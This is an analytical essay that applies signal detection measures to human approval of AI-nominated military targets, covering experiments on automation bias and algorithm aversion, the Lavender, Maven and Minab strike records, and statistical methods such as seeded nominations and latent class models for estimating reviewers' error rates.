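People who write about AI targeting disagree about whether soldiers trust machines too much or too little. Many legal and ethical scholars expect automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Others expect algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice or trusts it less than equally good advice from a human. Automation bias raises F, and algorithm aversion lowers H. The same operator can show both, approving some invalid nominations because the machine recommended them and rejecting some valid ones out of distrust.

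Some experiments with simulated strikes have found deference to the machine, some have found aversion and others have found no effect. Most report how often people changed their minds or decided correctly, rather than the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), but several give enough numbers to estimate those rates roughly.

In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned of automation bias in decision aids for time-critical work. She later described moral buffering, the idea that operators who leave a decision to a machine can share the blame with it and so feel less guilt. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues draw on this idea in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

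In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units in a command-and-control simulation. At the higher of two reliability levels, the automation's mistakes hurt performance more when it recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. This is relevant to machine-nominated targets because a nomination is also a recommended decision, but the results don't convert to H and F because people chose among several options.

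### Following a robot that guessed

The strongest evidence of deference comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them half the time, regardless of who was right.

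The table shows the results. The d′ values assume that people made both kinds of error equally often.

| | 135 students, in person | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgments reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final judgments correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| d′ of first judgments | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| d′ of final judgments when the robot disagreed | 0.19 | −0.44 |

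A negative d′ means that people were wrong more often than right. This could happen because most first judgments were correct, so a robot that disagreed at random mostly disagreed with correct ones.

A nomination system only ever labels people as enemies, so the cases that matter most are those where a person first thought they were civilians. Participants were less willing to reverse that judgment. In the in-person experiment, the odds that they went against their first judgment when deciding whether to fire were about 2.1 times as high after an initial judgment of "enemy" as after one of "civilian". The corresponding probabilities are very roughly 71% and 53%.

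Suppose the robot had said "enemy" every time and had overturned 53% of both correct and incorrect "civilian" judgments. H would rise from 72% to 87%, but F would rise from 28% to 66%, so c would fall from 0 to −0.77 and d′ from 1.17 to 0.71. The real effect might be smaller, because people were more willing to give up wrong judgments than right ones, and a robot that always said "enemy" would probably lose credibility.

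Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot did not deserve the trust it got. But participants could not have discovered that, because they got no feedback and the symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who is right 65% of the time and believes an adviser is better should accept its answer whenever they disagree. The participants were mistaken about the robot's ability, so this is not automation bias in the strict sense of ignoring contrary evidence.

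Participants also deferred selectively. In the in-person experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. This looks more like a shifted threshold than deference in a fixed share of cases. The robot's humanlike design made little difference. Online, people reversed 68% of their judgments when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65% when a machine disagreed through a text box, which is closer to what a targeting screen would show.

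### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

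Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those advised by the AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but the switching rate counts acceptance of both good and bad advice, so someone who switches more often could have a higher H as well as a higher F.

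People switched most often for a human analyst when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

People's practice scores averaged 2.65 out of 5, or 53% correct, when guessing would give 50%. Their d′ was therefore only about 0.15, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Because they could barely tell the aircraft apart, they had little accuracy to lose by taking advice from a competent source.

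Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and the civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that their military education may help.

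The 3.9% and 44.4% figures are not F and 1 − H, respectively. Each cadet did five of the easier rounds, the only ones in this analysis, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice. This gives about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues used as the denominator. The denominator therefore includes trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. For trials with wrong advice alone, their regression estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

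Cadets also seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice when they kept an answer that was already correct. If half of the 516 trials had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" make up 89% of them. But cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these trials they probably already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The finding that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore probably an artefact of the scoring.

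F must also include errors that people made before hearing any advice. If a cadet calls a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI agrees, that is a wrong approval, but it does not count as automation bias because the cadet never switched. The published rates also combine switches to "enemy" with switches to "friendly", but only switches to "enemy" are approvals.

The table gives a rough reconstruction for trials in which the AI labeled the aircraft "enemy". It uses practice scores to estimate the accuracy of first answers, and is based on the assumptions that both kinds of aircraft were equally hard to identify and that nobody changed an answer that matched the AI's.

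| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Enemy aircraft finally called enemy (H) | 88% | 62% |
| Friendly aircraft finally called enemy (F) | 31% | 66% |
| d′ | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| c | −0.34 | −0.36 |

On these assumptions, the AI's opinion moved both groups' thresholds by almost the same amount. The cadets made fewer errors because they could tell the aircraft apart, not because they were warier of the machine. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their regression and still found a difference, but five practice rounds measure one person's ability poorly, so the adjustment could easily miss much of the gap in ability. The civilians' estimated c is fairly robust, since it would still be about −0.37 if 65% of their first answers had been correct.

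There is better evidence that cadets used advice more sensibly than comparable civilians. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate (11.7% and 11.4%).

In 2009 Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published an experiment that measured the threshold directly. Twenty-four people did a simulated combat identification task, both unaided and with an aid modelled on devices that query a soldier's transponder. Such an aid can identify a friend but otherwise returns only "unknown", which leaves the person to decide whether to shoot. The researchers varied the aid's reliability, told half the participants how reliable it was, and measured reliance as the change in response bias. Bias tracked the aid's reliability more closely among participants who had been told it.

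### Soldiers who preferred a human source

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the main evidence for aversion. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the research as an experimental survey, so participants judged scenarios rather than working through a live queue.

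Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge scholars who assume that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. He argues that they have repeated the claim without evidence and overlooked research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

The natural interpretation in signal detection terms is that soldiers set a stricter threshold for the machine's recommendations, which would lower both H and F. This could be a bias, but it could also be reasonable if they assumed an intelligence officer had checked things the system had not. The effect of adding detail fits the second explanation, because people who can see the evidence have less need to guess what a recommendation is based on.

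A preference for human sources also doesn't rule out approving by default. Soldiers who approved 97% of the officers' invalid nominations and 90% of the machine's would show clear aversion to the machine, but they would still approve most of the people it wrongly nominated as targets. To test whether people rubber-stamp the machine's nominations, researchers need to know F for the machine, and a comparison with human advice gives only the difference in F between the two sources.

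A reader commenting on the abstract at Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wrote that the paper also found higher approval among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary. If so, some of the variation in c between operators has little to do with the machine.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found no preference for advice from a human over advice from a robot. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months of a course working with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant on tasks such as validating targets. They then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the robot or human advised them to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed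 their answer.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no group without advice, so some may have switched simply because the researchers kept asking. The question also had no correct answer, so the study can't measure d′. The advice may have changed the relative weight that cadets gave to civilian deaths. In target approval, such a change would move the best threshold.

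### Labels that made no detectable difference

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of a shoot-or-not experiment for the Australian Army, with 54 trainee officers in one and 27 in the other. Each participant controlled a remote weapon with a mouse, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI vision system, some of them wrong. The researchers blurred and darkened the footage for the second round because labels had made no difference in the first.

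The labels made no significant difference in the second experiment either. With clear footage, people decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect labels. With blurred footage, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, so people did best with incorrect labels, almost certainly by chance. The blurred round had only about 108 decisions for each type of label, so a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

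The participants' general readiness to shoot is more striking than the null result, though the paper describes them as reluctant. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer this reluctance from accuracy with clear footage, which they report as 96.1% when people should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. But if half of the clips showed a weapon, those rates would average 82.5%, and overall accuracy was 77.6%. The figures fit the overall accuracy if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right, which is how the caption of their chart divides them. This reading gives the following estimates.

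| Footage | Armed people shot (H) | Unarmed people shot (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 44% | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Blurred | 93% | 55% | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The trainees therefore had a lenient threshold, with or without a label. Blurring the footage lowered their sensitivity by more than a third but barely moved their threshold. The paper's statistical model also supports the finding of leniency. For one set of clear clips, with military clothing and an incorrect label, it estimates that people decided correctly 94% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 32% when he had an oddly shaped camera.

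The study offers little reassurance, because the trainees ignored the machine but were not cautious. They shot unarmed people in about half of the clips where they should have held fire. A correct label would have prevented many of those errors if the trainees had believed it.

The researchers told participants beforehand that labels could be wrong, and many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Dobos and colleagues, reporting on the same experiments, suggest that people also trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar device.

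### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how well people could judge for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues' participants relied on a fading memory, while the Australian trainees could watch a stranger raise an object. In the aircraft survey, people switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one identifying feature was completely hidden. A person with weak evidence should give more weight to advice, so the same operator might defer to the machine on a blurred image and ignore it on a clear one.

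Weak evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Civilians in the aircraft survey could barely tell the aircraft apart, yet they deferred less than people did to the robot. The advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so it contradicted the civilians' first answers about half the time. Even if they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in at most 46% of those cases, compared with 58% and 67% in the robot experiments. The robot introduced itself as a partner and described how it processed images, which may have made it seem more competent than an algorithm described in one line.

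Whether people can catch the machine's mistakes probably matters too. The trainees saw that some labels were plainly wrong and discounted the rest. Participants in the robot experiment could not tell that the robot was guessing, because they never learned the right answer. Operators in combat are likely somewhere in between, since they might spot a mislabelled ambulance but would have no easy way to tell that the system had identified the wrong man.

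Both the studies that found deference and those that found aversion suggest that higher stakes make people more cautious about killing. Participants in the robot experiments were harder to persuade to fire than to hold fire, and the Israeli soldiers were most reluctant to accept the machine's recommendation when many civilians could die. Both results would be expected if people raise their threshold for approval when a wrong approval would do more harm, but neither shows whether they raise it enough.

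Another commenter at Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, and contrasted the result with the report of 20-second reviews in Gaza. The objection is fair and also applies to the cadet studies. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed the invitations and offered a little course credit, so some cadets may have felt that the academy was testing them. But the participants who deferred to the robot also knew they were in an experiment, so being observed could make everyone more careful without explaining why some groups deferred and others did not.

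The studies also make different comparisons. Kahn and colleagues compare people's final answers with the correct ones, while *Black Box Warfare* compares trust in a machine with trust in a human. An operator could trust officers more than software and still trust the software too much, so both sides of the dispute can be right.

### Deference without a queue

These studies test whether people defer to a machine on a handful of decisions. None raised the request rate over a long session, so they don't test whether operators become more inclined to approve as nominations pile up. Participants in the aircraft, drone and shooting tasks made 10 or 12 decisions each, as many as an operator who gets 60 nominations an hour would face in 10 to 12 minutes. The Belgian cadet study varied the time allowed for each decision, but not the length of the shift or the queue. Tossell and colleagues' cadets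 worked with their adviser for three months, but the researchers tested the adviser's influence with only one dilemma.

The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a commander would tolerate. Researchers make errors common because, if 2% of nominations were invalid, only about one participant in five would see any among 12. But frequent errors remove the long run of correct nominations that could teach an operator to stop checking. They may also make participants averse to relying on the machine, which a more accurate machine would not.

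The Israeli soldiers' distrust is therefore evidence about an operator's starting threshold, but not about the threshold after 500 nominations. The distrust might persist, or it might fade if the system is repeatedly right.

Testing for drift would take a much longer but feasible experiment. To estimate an F of about 30% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 320 decisions on invalid nominations, and more if people differ widely. If 10% of nominations are invalid, they need 3,200 nominations for each part of the shift. Twenty people could review 160 each. To compare the beginning, middle and end of a shift, each person would review 480 nominations, which takes eight hours at 60 an hour. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment at a higher rate.

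## What combat records reveal about wrong approvals

The US campaign against Iran involved more than 13,000 strikes, but strike records alone aren't enough to calculate F, which also requires knowing how many of the rejected nominations were invalid. Armed forces sometimes check a target after striking it, but they almost never go back to a target they left alone to find out whether the machine had identified it correctly. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises in their studies because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks clear.

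The checks on approved targets can also be weak. A battle damage assessment usually records whether the weapon hit and what it destroyed. Imagery can show that a house collapsed without showing who lived there. After a strike near Galkayo, Somalia, in July 2021, US Africa Command announced an initial assessment that no civilians had been hurt, although the damage assessment was still pending. In the statement, reproduced in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the command reasoned that the area was remote and that the strike had targeted known fighters. The second reason is circular because it assumes that the command had identified the targets correctly.

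### Bounds from an incomplete record

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 nominations and approves 950, and later checks find that 10% of the approved ones (95) were invalid. Nobody checks the 50 rejected ones. If x of those were invalid, then

F = 95 / (95 + x)

H = 855 / (905 − x)

The table shows what the same record could mean. It uses the log-linear correction where a rate is exactly 100%.

| Invalid among the 50 rejected | H | F | d′ | c |
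|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 66% | 2.9 | −1.8 |
| 25 | 97% | 79% | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 94.5% | 100% | −1.0 | −2.1 |

If five of the 50 rejected nominations were invalid, the operator did no better than chance, because 10% of the approved nominations were invalid too. If all 50 were invalid, the operator never rejected a valid target and was good at telling valid nominations from invalid ones. If none were invalid, every rejection was a mistake and the operator did worse than chance.

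The record shows that F, the share of invalid nominations the operator approved, is at least 66%. The range of possible values narrows as approvals rise. With the same 10% error among approved targets, F lies between 91% and 100% for an operator who approves 990 of the 1,000 nominations, but between 19% and 100% for one who approves 700. A record can therefore show that an operator approved most of the invalid nominations without showing whether the operator could recognise them.

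These bounds assume that investigators check every approved target and classify each one correctly. Suppose they check only 300 of the 950 and find 30 invalid. If any number of the other 650 could be invalid, F lies between 37.5% and 100%, and H could be as low as 84%. A random sample of 300 would be much more informative, but investigations often begin because someone complained or the damage was conspicuous. Even if investigators check all 950 and find 95 invalid, they may have missed some. If they caught only half of the invalid targets, the true number is 190 and F is at least 79%.

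### Approval rates and review times

Without the post-strike checks, the 95% approval rate would be compatible with any F from zero to 100%. F would be zero if 95% of the nominations were valid and the operator judged every nomination correctly.

Review times have a similar weakness. A short review limits what the operator could have examined, but some checks take only seconds, and the operator or a colleague may have already studied the file. Long reviews don't guarantee a low F either, since a reviewer who spends two minutes on every nomination and approves them all has an F of 100%.

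A high approval rate combined with short reviews is reason to suspect that operators approved by default, especially if the decision needed evidence that nobody could have read in the time. These two facts don't prove it, because they don't show what an operator would have done with a recognisably invalid nomination.

### The 10% error figure for Lavender

Many accounts give Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants, an error rate of 10%. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) presented this as the system's error rate "in targeting". The figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to its anonymous sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that the system had correctly identified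 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised officers to adopt its lists.

The 10% is therefore an estimate of the share of the machine's nominations that were invalid, regardless of what reviewers decided, so it is compatible with any value of F. It is not the share of bombings that hit the wrong person, though the two would match if reviewers approved every nomination, forces struck approved targets at random, and every strike hit the person named.

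The 10% figure is rough even as an estimate of how often Lavender's marks are wrong. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The army's own staff decided which marks were correct, possibly using the same data as Lavender, and affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make an attack on someone lawful. The NZ Herald describes Lavender as giving each person a percentage score, so moving the cutoff would change the error rate. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 wrong marks, but only if the sample represents the whole list.

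The most common mistake may not have appeared in the sample. According to Common Dreams, an officer whom the investigation calls B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a suspect had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If the staff checked whether the named suspect belonged to Hamas, they could have scored such a case as correct even though the bomb would hit someone else.

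B. said he checked only that the target was male. That check would have caught none of those errors, because his examples of who might have the phone were all male. He described himself as nothing more than "a stamp of approval". This is one man's disputed account, but it is better evidence of approval by default than the reported 20-second reviews because he explained what he did and did not look at.

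### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Researchers can compare civilian deaths before and after the introduction of AI without knowing what each operator saw. Shabibi (2026) did this for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, in *Maven's dawn*, published jointly with The Intercept. Shabibi compared the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when US special forces began using Project Maven's computer vision at an airbase in Somalia. The first, second and fourth rows below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

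| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes explain about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. If the fractions in the last row mean 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

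The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two policies.

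The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could not compare assisted strikes with unassisted ones. The analysis also did not include a similar conflict without Maven, which might have shown how much harm would have risen anyway. Its conclusion that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm is fair, but the same data are poor evidence that AI increased it.

Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of wrong approvals. A strike on a valid target can kill bystanders, and a man targeted and killed by mistake may be officially recorded as a militant. The experts The Intercept cited thought relaxed standards made this misclassification more likely.

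Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the machine's role is unusually clear. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If the first finding stands, the strike would appear in military records as a correct approval, even if Barakat's account is true and the approval was wrong.

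### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children. As of June, the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians there but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

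The school building was on a US target list, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and the intelligence about the site was years old. Satellite images described by Brumfiel (2026) show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, so a reviewer with time to look could probably have found the mistake.

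It is less certain whether a machine nominated the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, also cites Bloomberg's reporting that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline blames only AI, although the officials named it as one of several contributing causes. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

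The accounts also differ on what the human reviewers could have known. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. If so, they shared the machine's error, and a stricter threshold would have helped only by making them reject well-supported targets too. But Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders ignored the warnings to avoid delaying the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software.

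If CNN's sources are right, the fault lay partly with people who had reason for doubt but went ahead. That looks more like a low threshold for approval than low sensitivity, though the low threshold was senior commanders' and perhaps not that of whoever reviewed the individual target. Both accounts could be true if the warnings never reached that reviewer. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision, but that doesn't tell us how closely anyone examined the target.

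Maven's involvement would not by itself show that it caused the error. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Almost any mistaken strike would therefore have involved Maven, even if the mistake came entirely from an old database. Investigators would need to show that Maven made the error more likely, for instance by leaving too little time to check old records.

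The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of this. Investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the November midterm elections. No public release appears to have followed. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, so uncertainty about what the missiles struck does not explain the delay.

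One confirmed mistake is not enough to estimate F, because nobody outside the military knows how many other invalid targets people approved or rejected. Minab is also unusually visible. A mistaken strike that killed one man in a house might never prompt an investigation, so the errors that become public are probably a poor sample of all wrong approvals.

### How official and independent counts differ

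The death counts for Minab have moved closer together. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths, then reduced the total to 156 in April. Airwars' minimum is 157, the same number a UN mission reported.

The Pentagon and Airwars disagree mainly about which incidents in the 2025 US bombing campaign in Yemen killed civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares Airwars' records of the campaign with a Pentagon report to Congress. The Pentagon accepted 153 civilian deaths in three incidents, while Airwars found at least 224 in at least 30 incidents. Where both give figures for the same incident, the figures are close. For the attack on Ras Isa port, the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths and Airwars counted at least 84.

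To estimate how often strikes go wrong, the number of incidents matters more than the number of deaths. The campaign involved more than 1,000 strikes. If each incident was one strike, roughly 0.3% of strikes killed civilians by the Pentagon's count, and about 3% by Airwars' count. The apparent error rates therefore differ tenfold, although the two death tolls differ by less than half.

The gap is wider in Somalia, where US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths since 2007. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167, based on incidents that the US has confirmed or that Airwars considers fairly reported. The before-and-after comparison counts 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole period, so it probably includes weaker reports too.

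Africa Command has since stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). By early December 2026, it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year.

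## Estimating an operator's sensitivity without ground truth

Analysts can rarely calculate F from combat records because almost nobody checks the rejected nominations. An armed force can address this by planting nominations whose validity it already knows, having several people judge the same nominations, randomly assigning similar nominations to different operators, or reviewing past decisions with more time. Each method depends on an assumption that is easier to defend in hospitals or airports than in targeting.

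### Planting nominations with known answers

The most direct method is to insert invalid nominations, or seeds, into the queue and count how many the operator approves. If the operator approves 10 of 50, the estimate of F is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Even if H were exactly 95%, d′ could be from 2.1 to 2.9. With 200 seeds and the same approval rate, the interval for F would still be 15% to 26%. An operator who approves none of 50 seeds could still have an F of 7%.

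Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds X-ray images of weapons to 1–4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. With about 100 tests per screener, real differences between screeners accounted for 70% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, which is adequate for a first indication. Reaching 90%, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, took about 480 tests per screener.

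The airport added images to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an operator who reviews 60 nominations an hour for eight hours would see about 14 seeds per shift, so 100 seeds would take about seven shifts and 480 seeds about 35.

Buser and colleagues checked the scores against covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the item. But screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Seeds can therefore help rank operators and show trends, but they probably overstate how well operators detect real targets.

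Realistic seeds would be harder to make for targeting. An armed force could reuse past mistakes, but discovered mistakes are probably easier to spot than those nobody noticed. A made-up nomination may have a giveaway, such as a missing sensor record. The seed must also be something the machine would nominate, because an object it would have filtered out is too easy to judge.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated projected images for visible flaws. About a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. If an operator recognises a third of the seeds as tests and rejects them all, a true F of 60% will appear to be 40%. Recognition could also distort comparisons between request rates. Suppose an operator approves 30% of real invalid nominations at every request rate, but recognises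 half of the seeds in a quiet hour and none in a busy one. The measured F would double from 15% in the quiet hour to 30% in the busy one.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If 2% of real nominations are invalid, adding seeds at the airport's rate raises the share of invalid nominations to 4.8%, and people become readier to report a problem when problems are more common. This effect may be a good reason to seed a queue, but the resulting F applies only to a seeded queue. Airport systems also tell screeners immediately whether a suspicious item was a test, and screeners who learn that it was not may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An operator might similarly approve a doubtful nomination after learning that it was not a seed.

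In a live queue, something must stop an approved seed from reaching a weapon. A block that checks approvals against a list of seeds would let through any seed missing from the list. Releasing only approvals that match a separate list of genuine nominations would be safer, because a missing entry would then stop a strike. But operators who know about the block may take approvals less seriously, since some of them don't count. An exercise avoids the physical danger, but the stakes aren't real and everyone knows it is a test.

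Invalid seeds can measure F but not sensitivity, because an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The airport data had the same gap, because the system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected but not how many of those rejections were false alarms. Many of the rejected bags contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers had not taken out. Targeting logs would have a similar problem if they recorded valid targets as rejected because of bad weather or a lack of aircraft. Inserting complete past nominations, some valid and some invalid, would measure both H and F.

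### Several reviewers and no answer key

When nobody knows which nominations are valid, an armed force can have several people judge the same ones independently, but how often they agree doesn't show how accurate they are. Suppose two equally good reviewers both approve 85% of nominations and both reject 5%, and each approves another 5% that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of nominations, but these results are consistent with very different values of the false-alarm rate, F.

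| Validity rate | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 97% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 50% |

The record can't settle which row is right because it contains too few numbers. Two yes-or-no reviews have four possible outcomes, and since the four shares add up to 100%, only three are free to vary. There are five unknowns: H and F for each reviewer, and the validity rate, v. (Assuming that the reviewers are equally good reduces the unknowns to three, but it also makes two of the outcomes equally common, which leaves only two free numbers.)

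Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, got around this problem for medical tests by applying the same two tests in two populations with different rates of disease. The second population adds three independent observed proportions but only one unknown, its rate of disease.

| Reviewers | Populations | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
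| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

In general, R reviewers and S populations give S(2^R − 1) free numbers and 2R + S unknowns. There are at least as many numbers as unknowns when S ≥ R/(2^(R−1) − 1), a rule that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* uses for tapeworm tests. This condition is necessary but not always sufficient. For example, if both populations have the same validity rate, the second adds no new information. Analysts must also assume that reviewers do better than chance, because swapping the labels "valid" and "invalid" would fit the data equally well.

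Statisticians call these latent class models, because they treat the true answer as a hidden category. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for fitting one to patient records. Applied to nominations, the method could start by treating the majority verdict on each one as the truth and estimating each reviewer's H and F from those verdicts. It would then use H and F to update the probability that each nomination is valid, and repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

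All of this depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a nomination is valid, one reviewer's answer tells us nothing about another's. The chance that two reviewers both approve is then

P(both approve) = v·H₁·H₂ + (1 − v)·F₁·F₂

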